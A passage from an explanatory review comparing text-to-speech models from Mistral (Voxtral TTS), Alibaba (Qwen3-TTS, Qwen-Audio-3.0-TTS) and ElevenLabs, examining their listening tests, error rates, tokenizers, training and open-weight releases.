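In Hindi, the error rate rose from 3.39% to 4.99%, while the UTMOSv2 score rose by 0.13, more than in any other language. Mistral does not explain the higher error rate. The selection may have favoured Hindi clips that sounded clean over clips with the correct words. A company planning a Hindi phone service would have had reason to prefer the earlier checkpoint, at least for accuracy.

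### Mistral's listening tests

Mistral ran two blind comparisons, one with stock voices and one with cloned voices. Listeners heard two clips and marked one as slightly or much better, or called both good or both bad. Three native speakers of the relevant dialect judged each pair, and the published win rates exclude ties. Mistral first converted all the audio to the same format so that listeners could not identify a system by its file quality.

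The stock-voice test used 77 prompts and four voices (a British woman, a British man, an American man and a French woman), each compared with a competitor's voice of the same sex and accent. When the systems had to infer the emotion from the text, Voxtral TTS won 58.3% of comparisons against Flash v2.5 and 55.4% against Eleven v3. When Mistral told each system which emotion to produce, Voxtral TTS won 51.0% against v3. For these instructions, v3 received a tag in brackets, while Voxtral TTS received a recording of the same speaker already expressing the emotion. The recording gives more guidance than the tag, so the 51.0% result probably overstates Voxtral TTS's relative performance slightly.

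Mistral does not state the number of votes, so the margin of error on these leads is unknown. If the three annotators each judged the 77 prompts once, there were 231 votes and the margin was about six points. The lead over Flash would then be real, but the 55.4% could be chance. If they judged all 77 prompts in each of the four voices, the margin would be about three points and the 55.4% would be a real lead too. In both cases 51.0% is a tie, and Mistral claims only parity with v3.

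Voxtral TTS lost clearly to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS, winning 35.4% of comparisons when the emotion was specified and 37.1% when it was implied. Those rates correspond to Elo deficits of about 105 and 92 points. Mistral put its win over ElevenLabs in the report's abstract but its loss to Google only in a table. The loss may have been the more important news for ElevenLabs. In March 2026 Voxtral, an open-weight model, had roughly caught up with ElevenLabs' most expressive voice, and a closed model from Google, a much larger company, was well ahead of Voxtral in the same test.

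In the cloning test, Mistral used recordings of two well-known speakers in each language and 60 text prompts. Listeners judged both naturalness and likeness to the original voice. They preferred Voxtral TTS to Flash v2.5 in 68.4% of comparisons overall, but the figure ranged from 49.4% in Dutch to 87.8% in Spanish. With only two speakers per language, one voice that Flash imitated badly could account for much of a high score.

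Using Flash, ElevenLabs' fast, cheap model, for the comparison also limits the result. *Voxtral TTS* includes no listening test of cloned voices against v3. Flash was a reasonable choice because Mistral was selling Voxtral TTS for voice agents, and the two models start speaking about equally fast. But an audiobook publisher wanting to clone a narrator would have been choosing among ElevenLabs' slower models, and the 68.4% doesn't indicate how Voxtral TTS compares with those.

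### Automatic scores against listeners' choices

Mistral also scored the models automatically on standard sets of test sentences. Voxtral TTS clearly led in speaker similarity. It scored 0.628 on the widely used SEED-TTS set, compared with 0.413 for Flash v2.5 and 0.392 for v3, and it led in all nine languages of a second set. These gaps are much wider than the ones that reversed when Xiang and colleagues switched to another scoring network.

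Word error rates were mixed. Voxtral TTS made fewer errors than v3 in Arabic, Spanish and Hindi, and more in the other six languages. It made fewer errors than Flash in four languages and more in five. Mistral measured the errors with a newer version of the recogniser that had produced the model's training transcripts. This may have given Voxtral TTS a small advantage, because it had in effect been trained to produce speech that this family of recognisers transcribes correctly.

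The table sets the results of the cloning test beside the automatic scores for the same two models.

| Language | Listeners preferring Voxtral TTS to Flash v2.5 | WER: Voxtral TTS | WER: Flash v2.5 | Similarity: Voxtral TTS | Similarity: Flash v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 87.8% | 0.51% | 0.49% | 0.762 | 0.541 |
| Hindi | 79.8% | 4.99% | 5.08% | 0.839 | 0.679 |
| Portuguese | 74.4% | 1.02% | 1.15% | 0.785 | 0.642 |
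| Arabic | 72.9% | 2.68% | 2.86% | 0.746 | 0.539 |
| German | 72.0% | 0.83% | 1.08% | 0.721 | 0.489 |
| English | 60.8% | 0.63% | 0.33% | 0.786 | 0.489 |
| Italian | 57.1% | 1.32% | 0.55% | 0.739 | 0.485 |
| French | 54.4% | 3.22% | 2.26% | 0.587 | 0.378 |
| Dutch | 49.4% | 1.99% | 0.83% | 0.720 | 0.598 |

Mistral trusts the listeners more than the automatic scores from UTMOSv2, and it has good reasons beyond the predictor's weak record. If its engineers had followed those scores, they would have set the guidance higher and shipped a model whose speech didn't reflect the mood of the text. UTMOSv2 is also poorly calibrated across languages. It gave all three systems about 4.3 in English and below 3 in French, and ElevenLabs and Mistral are unlikely to have failed at French to the same degree.

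Still, the table suggests that word error rate, an automatic score, deserves more credit than Mistral gives it. Voxtral TTS won at least 72% of the votes in the five languages where it matched or beat Flash on word errors, and at most 61% in the four where it made clearly more. Across the nine languages, the gap in error rate has a correlation of about 0.86 with the win rate, while the gap in speaker similarity has almost none (−0.04). The pattern could be an accident, since nine languages is a small sample and the two tests used different voices and sentences, but it fits the evidence that listeners notice wrong sounds. Voxtral TTS may have been far enough ahead on speaker similarity in every language that pronunciation mistakes decided its share of the votes.

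### What Mistral actually released

In its announcement, Mistral offers "a model with several reference voices" as open weights. The phrase is accurate but easy to misread, because the same page advertises a model that can adapt to a new voice from three seconds of audio. VentureBeat (2026) reported that Mistral was "releasing the full model weights".

The downloadable version of Voxtral TTS cannot clone a voice from a new recording. Mistral's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *Voxtral-4B-TTS-2603*, lists one 8 GB weights file, some small configuration files and a folder named "voice_embedding", which presumably holds the preset voices. *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, a guide for vLLM, a popular program that runs the model, states that the public weights omit the codec's encoder, which turns a recording into the tokens that the backbone needs. The decoder is included, so the model can speak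 in its preset voices, but a user who supplies a reference recording gets an error message. Cloning works only through Mistral's own service, where a developer can upload a clip with each request or save a voice for later.

Because of this omission, nobody can repeat the 68.4% cloning result with the downloaded model. The test with specified emotions can't be repeated either, unless the preset voices include the right moods. The stock-voice comparisons are the most relevant evidence for someone who wants to run the model on their own machines, but they cover only English and French.

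The missing encoder also removes the freedom to adapt the model, one of the usual advantages of open weights. A Welsh broadcaster, for example, could not train Voxtral TTS further on its own archive, because it would need the encoder to convert the recordings into tokens. Slator found that early complaints from developers on forums such as Reddit concentrated on the missing voice customisation and the non-commercial licence.

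Determined users can partly work around the gap. The analysis on daily.dev describes a way to recover a recording's tokens with the decoder alone. The program starts with a guess at the tokens, then repeatedly decodes them, compares the sound with the recording and adjusts them to reduce the difference. An eight-second clip took about an hour on an Apple computer and produced only an approximate clone. A researcher who needs one voice could tolerate this, but it wouldn't work for an app whose customers each supply their own.

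Withholding the encoder protects Mistral's paid cloning service and makes it harder to impersonate people with software that Mistral can't monitor. The company may have intended both effects.

### The closed successor

Mistral announced a new family of speech models, Voxtral 3, on 20 October 2026. Its speech generator, Voxtral Mini TTS 3, supports more than 35 languages, according to Mistral's *Voxtral 3*, and adjusts its emotion and pace to the conversation. Several additions resemble features that ElevenLabs already sold. Users can now direct a voice with 34 written tags for emotion and two for pace, according to Mistral's *Voice*. Pro Voice makes a closer copy of a speaker's voice from 30 minutes of recordings, much like ElevenLabs' Professional Voice Clones.

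Voxtral Mini TTS 3 is a closed model that nobody can download. Bartlett (2026), in *Mistral's new voice model stays on Mistral's servers*, points out that Mistral had put something from every earlier Voxtral generation on Hugging Face. Mistral advertises "self-deployment", but Le Recul's *Voxtral 3* (2026) reports that customers have to contact the sales team to run the system on their own servers. Le Recul adds that Mistral still labels the model a public preview.

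Mistral began restricting access to its Voxtral models in March, when it released Voxtral TTS under a non-commercial licence and without its encoder. The licence for earlier Voxtral models had allowed commercial use. In October Mistral released a successor without publishing its weights. The documentation page *Voxtral TTS* has marked the March model as deprecated since 31 October and directs new projects to the successor. In early December 2026 the company's catalogue listed no other speech generator.

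Copies of the March weights will keep working, but they won't change. Mistral tested the model against Flash v2.5 and Eleven v3, but ElevenLabs now sells v4 and v4 Turbo.

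## Qwen3-TTS, Alibaba's open-weight family

Alibaba's Qwen team, best known for its language models, released Qwen3-TTS on 22 January (Qwen, 2026), two months before Mistral published Voxtral TTS. Its previous speech generator, Qwen3-TTS-Flash, was closed, as the developer Simon Willison noted when it came out in September 2025. Alibaba released the Qwen3-TTS weights under the Apache 2.0 licence and included the encoder, the component that Mistral later withheld, so anyone can clone a voice from a new recording on their own computer.

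### Cloned, preset and designed voices

The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* describes ten models with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters. Each uses one of two speech tokenizers, called 25Hz and 12Hz after their frames per second of audio (the second is really 12.5). According to the abstract, both tokenizers are being released, but the five models Alibaba put online all use the 12Hz one. Ecosyste.ms' *Qwen3-TTS* (2026), a copy of the project's README from February, lists the other models as coming "in the near future". The download commands on Qwen's Python package page also include only 12Hz models.

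| Released model | Sizes | Source of the voice | Follows written directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.6B, 1.7B | A recording of about three seconds | No |
| CustomVoice | 0.6B, 1.7B | Nine preset voices | 1.7B only |
| VoiceDesign | 1.7B | A written description | Yes |

(Qwen's page for the smaller CustomVoice model also advertises written directions, such as "Speak in a very happy tone", which contradicts both the technical report and the README.)

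None of the five released models can both clone a voice and follow written directions. Base can clone, while only the larger CustomVoice model and VoiceDesign accept directions. A publisher that clones its narrator's voice with Base therefore can't ask for a whisper, which it could do with an audio tag in Eleven v4. A model called VoiceEditing does both, but it uses the 25Hz tokenizer and is not among the five.

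To reuse a designed voice, the README suggests generating a short clip with VoiceDesign, then giving that clip to Base to clone. Its example is a 17-year-old boy with a tenor voice whose vowels tighten when he is nervous. A game studio could use the clip to keep the boy's voice the same across hundreds of lines, though it would probably need another clip for scenes where he is angry.

The preset voices suit some markets much better than others. Five are native Chinese speakers, two of them with Beijing or Sichuan accents. The others are two English-speaking men, a Japanese woman and a Korean woman. Each voice can speak all ten of the model's languages, but Qwen recommends using a speaker's native language for the best quality. German, French, Russian, Portuguese, Spanish and Italian have no native preset voice, and English has no female one.

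### Two ways of compressing speech

The 25Hz tokenizer stores each 40 milliseconds of audio as a single token, chosen from a codebook, or table, of 32,768 entries. Each token takes 15 bits, so a second of speech takes 375 bits. The sentence about the train to Bath becomes 60 tokens.

Alibaba built this tokenizer from Qwen2-Audio, a model that takes recordings as input. Engineers first trained it to compress audio into single tokens and transcribe the speech from them, so the tokens had to preserve the words. They then trained it so that the same tokens could also be used to rebuild a mel-spectrogram, a chart of how much energy a sound has at each pitch and moment. This second stage made transcription worse, raising the word error rate on Common Voice's English recordings from 7.51% to 10.40%. Alibaba accepted the higher error rate because the tokens now held more information about how the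 speaker sounded.

At 375 bits per second, most of the acoustic detail is missing. A flow-matching network fills it in, and a vocoder then produces the waveform. The flow-matching network needs some later tokens before it can start, which delays the first sound.

The 12Hz tokenizer keeps far more of the sound. It has 80-millisecond frames, like Voxtral's, and stores each one as 16 tokens from codebooks of 2,048 entries. Its bitrate is

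12.5 × 16 × log₂ 2048 = 12.5 × 16 × 11 = 2,200 bits per second

which is almost the same as Voxtral's 2,139. One token in each frame is semantic. During training, WavLM, a network that learned from speech without transcripts, served as the model for what this token should represent.

The other 15 tokens are acoustic, and each corrects the error left by the ones before it. Suppose a value should be 0.83. One token might contribute 0.8, the next 0.04 and the next −0.01. Real codebook entries are lists of numbers, but they add up in the same way. Voxtral's 36 acoustic tokens don't depend on one another in this way, because each rounds a separate number. Because Qwen's tokens hold so much detail, its decoder can be a small network that doesn't need future frames, so it can turn each frame into sound as soon as it arrives.

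Alibaba tested the 12Hz tokenizer by compressing and restoring 2,620 English recordings. The restored voices had a speaker similarity of 0.95 to the originals, compared with 0.87 for Mimi, which used the same number and size of codebooks. Mistral's codec beat Mimi by only 0.014 at about the same bitrate. The two companies used different recordings, so the comparison is indirect, but Qwen's codec probably preserves more of a speaker's identity than Voxtral's.

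### Text and audio on parallel tracks

Qwen3-TTS has what Alibaba calls a dual-track design, in which each position in the model's input combines a piece of text with a frame of audio. The model can predict the next frame as soon as a new piece of text arrives. It can begin speaking after receiving a single character, according to its README, whereas Voxtral TTS receives the whole text before it generates any audio.

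This helps when a chatbot is still writing its answer. The model can start speaking "The last train" before the chatbot has produced "leaves at nine". But it has to set the pitch and pace of the opening words before it receives the rest of the sentence, which might turn it into a question. The same model can also wait for the full text, which makes more sense for an audiobook.

Two networks generate each frame. The main one, which began as a Qwen3 language model, predicts the semantic token, and a smaller one then predicts the 15 acoustic tokens. In phoonnx, a community conversion that splits the 0.6B model into separate files, the main network has 28 layers and runs once per frame, while the smaller one uses each token to predict the next. For the train sentence, the main network runs 30 times and the smaller one produces 450 tokens.

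Mistral built a similar version of Voxtral TTS that generated acoustic tokens in sequence, and found that listeners preferred the version with flow matching. That result may not carry over to Qwen3-TTS, whose tokens have a natural order because each refines the last.

### Training

Alibaba trained the models on more than five million hours of speech. *Raon-OpenTTS* (2026), a project that publishes both its models and its data, describes this data as proprietary. Others can therefore download the trained models but can't repeat the training.

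Pre-training had three stages. The models first learned from the whole collection how text in ten languages corresponds to speech. Alibaba then trained them further on selected high-quality recordings, because noisy ones had caused the models to invent or garble words. In the last stage, it raised the maximum length of an example from 8,192 tokens to 32,768 and added more long recordings. At 25 tokens a second, this raised the limit from about five and a half minutes of speech to nearly 22, which made it possible for the 25Hz models to produce ten minutes in one pass.

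Alibaba then refined the models with direct preference optimisation, as Mistral did, but used human feedback instead of automatic measures to pick the better and worse clips. This should have brought the models closer to what listeners like, though the technical report has no before-and-after listening test.

Alibaba next trained the models with GSPO, a reinforcement learning method that generates several outputs for the same input and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. It scored the outputs with fixed rules but doesn't say what they rewarded. If they penalised transcription errors, the models' low error rates partly reflect training for that measure. Alibaba says its approach avoids overfitting to speech recognisers, but the technical report includes no human ratings to support this. Finally, Alibaba trained the base models further on particular speakers to create the preset voices.

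### Word errors on Seed-TTS

Alibaba's main accuracy result comes from Seed-TTS, a public test in which a model clones a voice from a short recording and reads a new sentence. The 12Hz 1.7B model had an error rate of 0.77% in Chinese and 1.24% in English, the lowest English rate among the systems Alibaba compared. In Chinese, CosyVoice 3, another Alibaba model, did better at 0.71%, while the commercial MiniMax-Speech had 0.83%.

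The smaller 12Hz model came close, with error rates of 0.92% in Chinese and 1.32% in English. With 1.1 billion more parameters, the larger model makes about one fewer error per 1,250 English words. Someone who needs only clear English from a modest computer loses little accuracy with the 0.6B version. Both 12Hz models beat the 25Hz models of the same size, and Alibaba suggests that fewer steps per second make it easier to keep track of a sentence.

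Outside researchers have confirmed Qwen3-TTS's English ranking better than the error rate Alibaba reported. *Raon-OpenTTS* found that Qwen3-TTS had the lowest error rate of the models it compared. Guan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *VoxMel TTS Technical Report*, list the 1.7B model's error rate as 1.66% in English and 1.22% in Chinese. The English figure differs from Alibaba's by 0.42 points, twice Alibaba's reported lead over CosyVoice 3. Different software, settings or averaging could explain why the figures in both languages differ from Alibaba's.

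In Guan and colleagues' table, only their own new model, VoxMel, beat Qwen3-TTS in English, with an error rate of 1.15%, while nine systems beat it in Chinese. VoxMel was trained on 100,000 hours of data, a fiftieth of the five million hours Alibaba used, so Alibaba's larger dataset may matter less for accuracy on short sentences than for other qualities.

### The comparison with ElevenLabs

Alibaba compared its models with MiniMax-Speech and Eleven Multilingual v2 in ten languages, using a test set from MiniMax. It claimed that its models had the highest speaker similarity in all ten and the lowest error rate in six. The table gives the results for the 12Hz 1.7B model, the larger of the two downloadable cloning models.

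| Language | WER: Qwen3-TTS | WER: MiniMax | WER: Multilingual v2 | Similarity: Qwen3-TTS | Similarity: MiniMax | Similarity: Multilingual v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.93% | 2.25% | 16.03% | 0.799 | 0.780 | 0.677 |
| English | 0.93% | 2.16% | 2.34% | 0.775 | 0.756 | 0.613 |
| German | 1.24% | 1.91% | 0.57% | 0.775 | 0.733 | 0.614 |
| Italian | 0.95% | 1.54% | 1.74% | 0.817 | 0.699 | 0.579 |
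| Portuguese | 1.53% | 1.88% | 1.33% | 0.817 | 0.805 | 0.711 |
| Spanish | 1.13% | 1.03% | 1.08% | 0.814 | 0.762 | 0.615 |
| Japanese | 3.82% | 3.52% | 10.65% | 0.788 | 0.776 | 0.738 |
| Korean | 1.76% | 1.75% | 1.87% | 0.799 | 0.776 | 0.700 |
| French | 2.86% | 4.10% | 5.22% | 0.714 | 0.628 | 0.535 |
| Russian | 3.21% | 4.28% | 3.88% | 0.792 | 0.761 | 0.676 |

Alibaba led in six languages by entering four models and counting the best one in each language. The 12Hz 1.7B model alone leads in five and trails in Korean by less than 0.01 points, effectively a tie. It beats ElevenLabs in seven languages, with the largest gaps in Chinese and Japanese. ElevenLabs leads clearly in German but only slightly in Portuguese and Spanish.

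The similarity result doesn't depend on picking the best of four models, since this one model beats both competitors in every language. Mistral later found a similar weakness in Flash v2.5 and Eleven v3, so ElevenLabs' models before v4 probably do have low similarity, at least as these networks measure it.

The age of the ElevenLabs model is a more serious problem. Multilingual v2 dates from 2023, and by January 2026 ElevenLabs also offered Flash v2.5 and the alpha version of Eleven v3. Alibaba may have had a reason to avoid an alpha model, but it could have tested Flash. The results show that Qwen3-TTS, a free model, had overtaken Multilingual v2 on two automatic measures, but not how it compared with ElevenLabs' best voices at the time. They also predate v4 by eight months.

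Alibaba also did not report a test in which people chose between its speech and ElevenLabs'. The abstract mentions "subjective" benchmarks, but the ElevenLabs comparison contains only error rates and similarity scores.

Alibaba separately tested how well voices carry over from one language to another, mainly against CosyVoice 3. The 12Hz 1.7B model made fewer errors in eight of the twelve language pairs. For Chinese voices reading Korean, its error rate was 4.82%, compared with 14.4% for CosyVoice 3. The technical report also credits the model with less "accent drift", but error rates are weak evidence about accents.

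### Following written directions

InstructTTSEval tests whether speech matches a written description of how it should sound, with three scores each in Chinese and English. Google's Gemini was clearly ahead among models with ready-made voices. The Gemini Flash model averaged about 87 across the six scores, compared with about 73 for the released 12Hz CustomVoice model and about 60 for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini-tts.

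Most of Qwen's lead over OpenAI comes from Chinese speech. On one Chinese measure, Qwen scored 83.0 and GPT-4o-mini-tts scored 54.9, while on the matching English measure they scored 77.3 and 76.4. An English-language company that switched from OpenAI's model to Qwen's would gain less than the average lead.

VoiceDesign did better against its competitors in the part of the test that required inventing a voice from a description. It led the open models on every score in both languages. The voice company Hume, tested only in English, was about level with Qwen on one score (83.0 to 82.9) and well behind on the other two. ElevenLabs also sells voice design, but Alibaba included no ElevenLabs models in either part of the test.

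### Long speech

To test longer speech, Alibaba used 100 texts of 200 to 2,000 words, the longest of which would take more than ten minutes to read aloud, and transcribed the results with its own speech recogniser. The text of the technical report gives the 25Hz 1.7B model error rates of 1.533% in Chinese and 1.571% in English, but the table gives 1.517% and 1.225%. The figures below come from the table, though the 25Hz model has the lowest error rate in both languages on either set.

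| Model | Chinese WER | English WER |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS 25Hz 1.7B | 1.517% | 1.225% |
| Qwen3-TTS 12Hz 1.7B | 2.356% | 2.812% |
| VibeVoice | 22.619% | 1.780% |
| VoxCPM | 4.835% | 7.474% |
| Higgs Audio v2 | 5.505% | 6.917% |

This reverses the result for short sentences, where the 12Hz models made fewer errors. In a 2,000-word English text, the 25Hz model would make about 25 errors and the 12Hz model about 56. Alibaba suggests that tokens closer to the words than to the details of the sound help a model stay accurate over a long passage. Small errors in the acoustic detail are less likely to build up if the main network doesn't have to predict that detail.

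This is the most relevant result in the technical report for an audiobook publisher, but it comes from a model that isn't among the five released. The downloadable model makes more than twice as many errors in English and also trails Microsoft's VibeVoice. Alibaba included no ElevenLabs model in this comparison, and it measured word accuracy but not whether the narrator still sounded like the same person at the end.

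### Outside tests of the released models

*Beyond the Benchmark* (Baroudi, Labrak et al., 2026) tested whether listeners could tell voice clones from real people. Each of three annotators heard a real clip from a meeting and a clone saying the same words, then picked the one they thought was real. They picked Qwen3-TTS's clone in 27.0% or 35.6% of rounds, depending on the cloning method. They would pick a perfect clone about 50% of the time. The other models' clones, all from downloadable models, were picked much less often: 9% for Chatterbox, 6% for XTTS-v2 and 1% for F5-TTS.

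The annotators noticed that the clones lacked breaths and background noise and kept too steady a pace. Some of these cues come from the setting, since a meeting room has more background noise than a recording studio. Listeners in *Raon-OpenTTS*'s tests judged Qwen3-TTS more favorably, rating it only 0.13 points less natural than a reference on average, compared with 0.68 points for F5-TTS.

Baroudi and colleagues' results also weaken the case for relying on similarity scores. On the meeting recordings, F5-TTS had the highest combined score for matching the speaker, yet its clones fooled almost nobody. So Qwen3-TTS's higher similarity scores in Alibaba's test don't mean people would find its clones more convincing than ElevenLabs'.

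The same study compared Base's two ways of cloning a voice, from a recording and its transcript or from only a list of numbers. Alibaba says the transcript method gives better rhythm, but Baroudi and colleagues found that the list of numbers came closer to the real speaker's timing in all four kinds of speech they tested. Both findings may be right, because the transcript method could copy the recording's rhythm faithfully even when the speaker would have said the new sentence differently. The transcript method reproduced timbre better when the recording was clean.

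An error in the transcript can make the model repeat, skip or invent words. When Baroudi and colleagues replaced one word, the share of clips with signs of these faults rose from 1.1% to 14.4%, and with three-word transcripts it reached 65%. They flagged clips by their length, which overstates the true rates but still allows comparison. In 7% of clips, the model spoke the wrong word aloud, usually near the start. An app that automatically transcribes its users' recordings should ask them to say more than a few words, or use the list of numbers.

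AASIST, a fake-speech detector trained on recordings from 2019, offered little protection. It flagged 1% of the clones Qwen3-TTS made from only the list of numbers in the meeting test, and wrongly flagged 17% of the real clips. A newer detector might do better. Alibaba can't monitor or block cloning by people who run Base themselves.

The preset voices look less impressive in a broader test. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird et al., 2026) collected 785,679 human ratings of 31 set-ups on seven qualities, including acting and reliability. Its account of the leaders doesn't mention Qwen3-TTS, Eleven v3 or Multilingual v2. The small open model Kokoro-82M came first for keeping a voice stable in long recordings. The researchers work for Hume, which sells voice models, but raters didn't know which system they were hearing. Buyers who want a free narrator have reason to try other open models before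 settling on Alibaba's.

### Downloads and derived models

Developers took up Qwen3-TTS quickly. By 4 February, 13 days after the release, its GitHub page had 6,807 stars (bookmarks) and 824 forks (copies for people's own development). In August, Hugging Face showed 1,343,473 downloads in the previous month for the 0.6B CustomVoice model and 534,049 for the 0.6B Base model.

One company starting many new servers could account for thousands of these downloads, because Alibaba's software downloads the weights automatically when a program first loads a model. The figures therefore don't show how many users the models have, but they do show steady use seven months after the release and, at least for the smaller models, more interest in preset voices than in cloning.

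Derived models give a better idea of what people do with the weights. In August, Hugging Face listed 24 fine-tuned versions of the two 0.6B models, 19 of them based on Base, and 39 compressed ones. Much of the public work therefore makes the models easier to run, without training them further. Serveurperso's *Qwen3-TTS GGUF*, which runs on ordinary processors as well as graphics cards, shrinks the 0.6B model and its tokenizer to less than 900 MB in total. It had 434,679 downloads of its own in a month.

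In *X2Streaming-TTS-1.7B*, the robot maker X Square Robot uses Alibaba's full release to train the 1.7B Base model on a Mandarin service voice. The company uses the resulting model in its robots' conversation system. The Welsh broadcaster that couldn't train Voxtral TTS on its archive could convert its recordings with Alibaba's encoder and train Base on them. It would need a lot of audio, because Welsh isn't one of the ten languages Qwen3-TTS supports. It would also have to maintain the model itself, since Alibaba's later Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS, which Xiang and colleagues describe, is closed.

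## The closed models that competed with ElevenLabs for first place

In July 2026, two months before v4, Artificial Analysis ranked Alibaba's closed model Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS first among models using voices supplied by their makers. Its lead over Speechify's Simba 3.2, also a closed model, was within the margin of error, according to Xiang and colleagues.

### How Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS works

Alibaba released the model on 20 July, six months after Qwen3-TTS. It comes in a Flash version for live conversation and a Plus version for recordings, and supports 16 languages and 20 Chinese dialect regions. Although it shares a brand with Qwen3-TTS, it descends from a separate Alibaba series called CosyVoice and compresses speech very differently.

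Its tokenizer cuts audio into 80-millisecond frames, as Voxtral's does, but stores each frame as a single token. It reduces the frame to ten numbers and rounds each to one of three levels, which gives 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible codes. The bitrate is

12.5 × log₂ 59,049 = 12.5 × 15.85 ≈ 198 bits per second

which is less than a tenth of the rate for Voxtral TTS or the released Qwen3-TTS models. The sentence about the train to Bath becomes 30 tokens, compared with 480 for Qwen3-TTS and 1,110 for Voxtral TTS.

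CosyVoice 3 used 25 tokens a second. Halving that rate while keeping the same 6,561 codes raised the error rate on English test sentences from 2.57% to 3.21% and lowered speaker similarity from 0.736 to 0.616. Enlarging the codebook to 59,049 codes made both results better than they had been at the original rate, with an error rate of 2.37% and a similarity of 0.775.

As with Qwen3-TTS's 25Hz tokenizer, a flow-matching network adds the detail that the tokens leave out. In CosyVoice 3 that network received only the tokens, but in the new model it receives the language model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers from which the language model chooses each token. Two readings of "nine", one bored and one anxious, might share a token but would have different hidden states. Training can now also use errors in the sound to correct the language model.

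Mistral similarly fed the vector *h* to Voxtral's flow-matching network. However, Voxtral's network produces codec tokens one frame at a time, while Alibaba's produces a mel-spectrogram in chunks, and a vocoder then turns it into a waveform. Xiang and colleagues tested several versions of the tokenizer but published no comparison with and without the hidden states, so it is unclear how much those states help.

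### Five stages of training

Alibaba first trained the language model and the flow-matching network separately. In the second stage, it connected them through the hidden states and trained them together, finishing with a smaller set of clean, expressive recordings. It saved these recordings until late in training so that the model would retain the languages and styles it had learned from the larger collection.

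The third stage applied reinforcement learning to the language model alone. Alibaba used GRPO, which, like the GSPO method behind Qwen3-TTS, compares several attempts at the same input:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four readings of a sentence score 3, 4, 4 and 5, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 0.71. The advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, so training makes the last reading more likely and the first less likely.

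Alibaba disclosed what it rewarded in this model, which it had not done for Qwen3-TTS. The score combines four terms: correct words, plausible length, variety between attempts, and natural pauses and pacing. The last two are needed because a model rewarded only for correct words might settle into a flat delivery that speech recognisers transcribe easily. Alibaba computes all four from the tokens, without generating any sound, so each attempt takes little compute. It later added a reward for speaking the requested dialect.

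In the fourth stage, Alibaba froze the language model and trained the flow-matching network to produce clean speech from poor reference recordings, such as phone calls, Bluetooth microphone audio, speech with strong echo and speech through a mask. A customer who can supply only an old voicemail might benefit more from this than from a small improvement on studio recordings.

The final stage applied reinforcement learning to the flow-matching network. Flow matching follows a fixed path from its starting noise, so Alibaba added randomness to the early steps to create variations that it could compare. Their score was

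score = λ₁ × similarity / s₁ + λ₂ × intelligibility / s₂ + λ₃ × DNSMOS / s₃

where each λ is a weight and each s is the standard deviation of that measure within the batch. DNSMOS is a network that predicts how listeners would rate audio quality. If similarity typically varies by 0.02 and DNSMOS by 0.2, dividing by these figures stops DNSMOS from dominating merely because its numbers are larger.

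Xiang and colleagues evaluate the finished model on DNSMOS and speaker similarity, which also served as rewards in training, so its high scores on them partly reflect that training. They don't name the network that supplied the similarity reward. Most of their similarity results come from ERes2Net, which gives CosyVoice 3 much higher scores than the alternative network does.

### Word errors against Eleven v3 and Alibaba's free model

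For the multilingual test, Xiang and colleagues ran Eleven v3 through its public API and Qwen3-TTS from its public weights. This is a more useful comparison than the one in the *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report*, which used ElevenLabs' model from 2023. The table gives error rates for the ten languages that all three models support. (For Chinese, Japanese and Korean, the rates count characters instead of words.)

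| Language | Eleven v3 | Qwen3-TTS 12Hz 1.7B (open) | Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 4.46% | 3.09% | 3.35% |
| English | 3.61% | 3.67% | 4.25% |
| Japanese | 5.71% | 6.48% | 4.78% |
| Korean | 5.46% | 5.64% | 4.30% |
| German | 3.64% | 3.31% | 4.00% |
| Spanish | 3.92% | 3.22% | 3.08% |
| French | 9.31% | 9.05% | 9.77% |
| Italian | 4.68% | 4.01% | 3.82% |
| Russian | 5.38% | 7.40% | 4.68% |
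| Portuguese | 2.33% | 2.71% | 1.99% |
| Average | 4.85% | 4.86% | 4.40% |

Qwen3-TTS and Eleven v3 each won five of the first ten languages, and their averages differed by 0.01 points. In Alibaba's own test, a model that anyone can download therefore matched ElevenLabs' best model of the time on accuracy. Alibaba's closed model did better than both on average, but it made more errors than Eleven v3 in English, German and French. It beat v3 in all six of the test's other languages, including Arabic, Thai and Vietnamese. Its average error rate across all 16 languages was 3.96%, almost the same as the 4.00% of MiniMax's closed Speech 2.8 HD.

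The gap widened when a voice had to speak another language. Xiang and colleagues tested twelve pairings of Chinese, English, Japanese and Korean, and Qwen3-TTS and the newer, closed Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS both made fewer errors than Eleven v3 in every one. Qwen3-TTS also made fewer errors than Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS in four. For an English voice reading Japanese, the error rates, which don't measure accent, were 12.4% for Eleven v3, 7.21% for Qwen3-TTS and 6.66% for Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS.

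### Likeness, long readings and direction

Eleven v3 did worst on likeness to the reference speaker. On a set of difficult English texts, it had the lowest error rate of the eight models, 5.84% compared with 6.71% for Alibaba's Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS, but its similarity score was 0.489 compared with 0.766 for Alibaba's model. Alibaba's choice of reward may have widened this gap but can't explain all of it, because Mistral also measured low similarity for v3 in its own tests. When ElevenLabs launched v4, it highlighted its new way of capturing a speaker's identity, which suggests that it also saw this as a weakness.

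The same pattern held for reference recordings made in echoing rooms. With its noise-removal mode on, Eleven v3 had a lower error rate than Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS (0.58% versus 0.69%) and slightly cleaner sound, but its voice similarity was only 0.444, compared with 0.741 for Qwen. A customer cloning a voice from a poor recording would probably get clear speech from either model, but a closer likeness from Qwen.

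Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS was weaker on long passages. It can generate up to three minutes of audio at once, so a ten-hour audiobook would take at least 200 pieces, compared with about 60 for v4. On English passages of roughly one and a half to three minutes, its error rate was 5.00%, compared with 4.81% for Qwen3-TTS and 3.20% for VoxCPM2, another downloadable model. It stayed closer to the reference voice than either of them, so a producer would have to choose between fewer errors and a closer voice match. Xiang and colleagues included no ElevenLabs model in this test.

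They also left ElevenLabs out of a deliberately hard test of expressions such as "$4.8M", "V3.2.1" and chemical formulas. Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS had the best overall result but read only 65.7% of the English cases acceptably, compared with 60.5% for Qwen3-TTS. A Gemini model marked the readings from transcripts.

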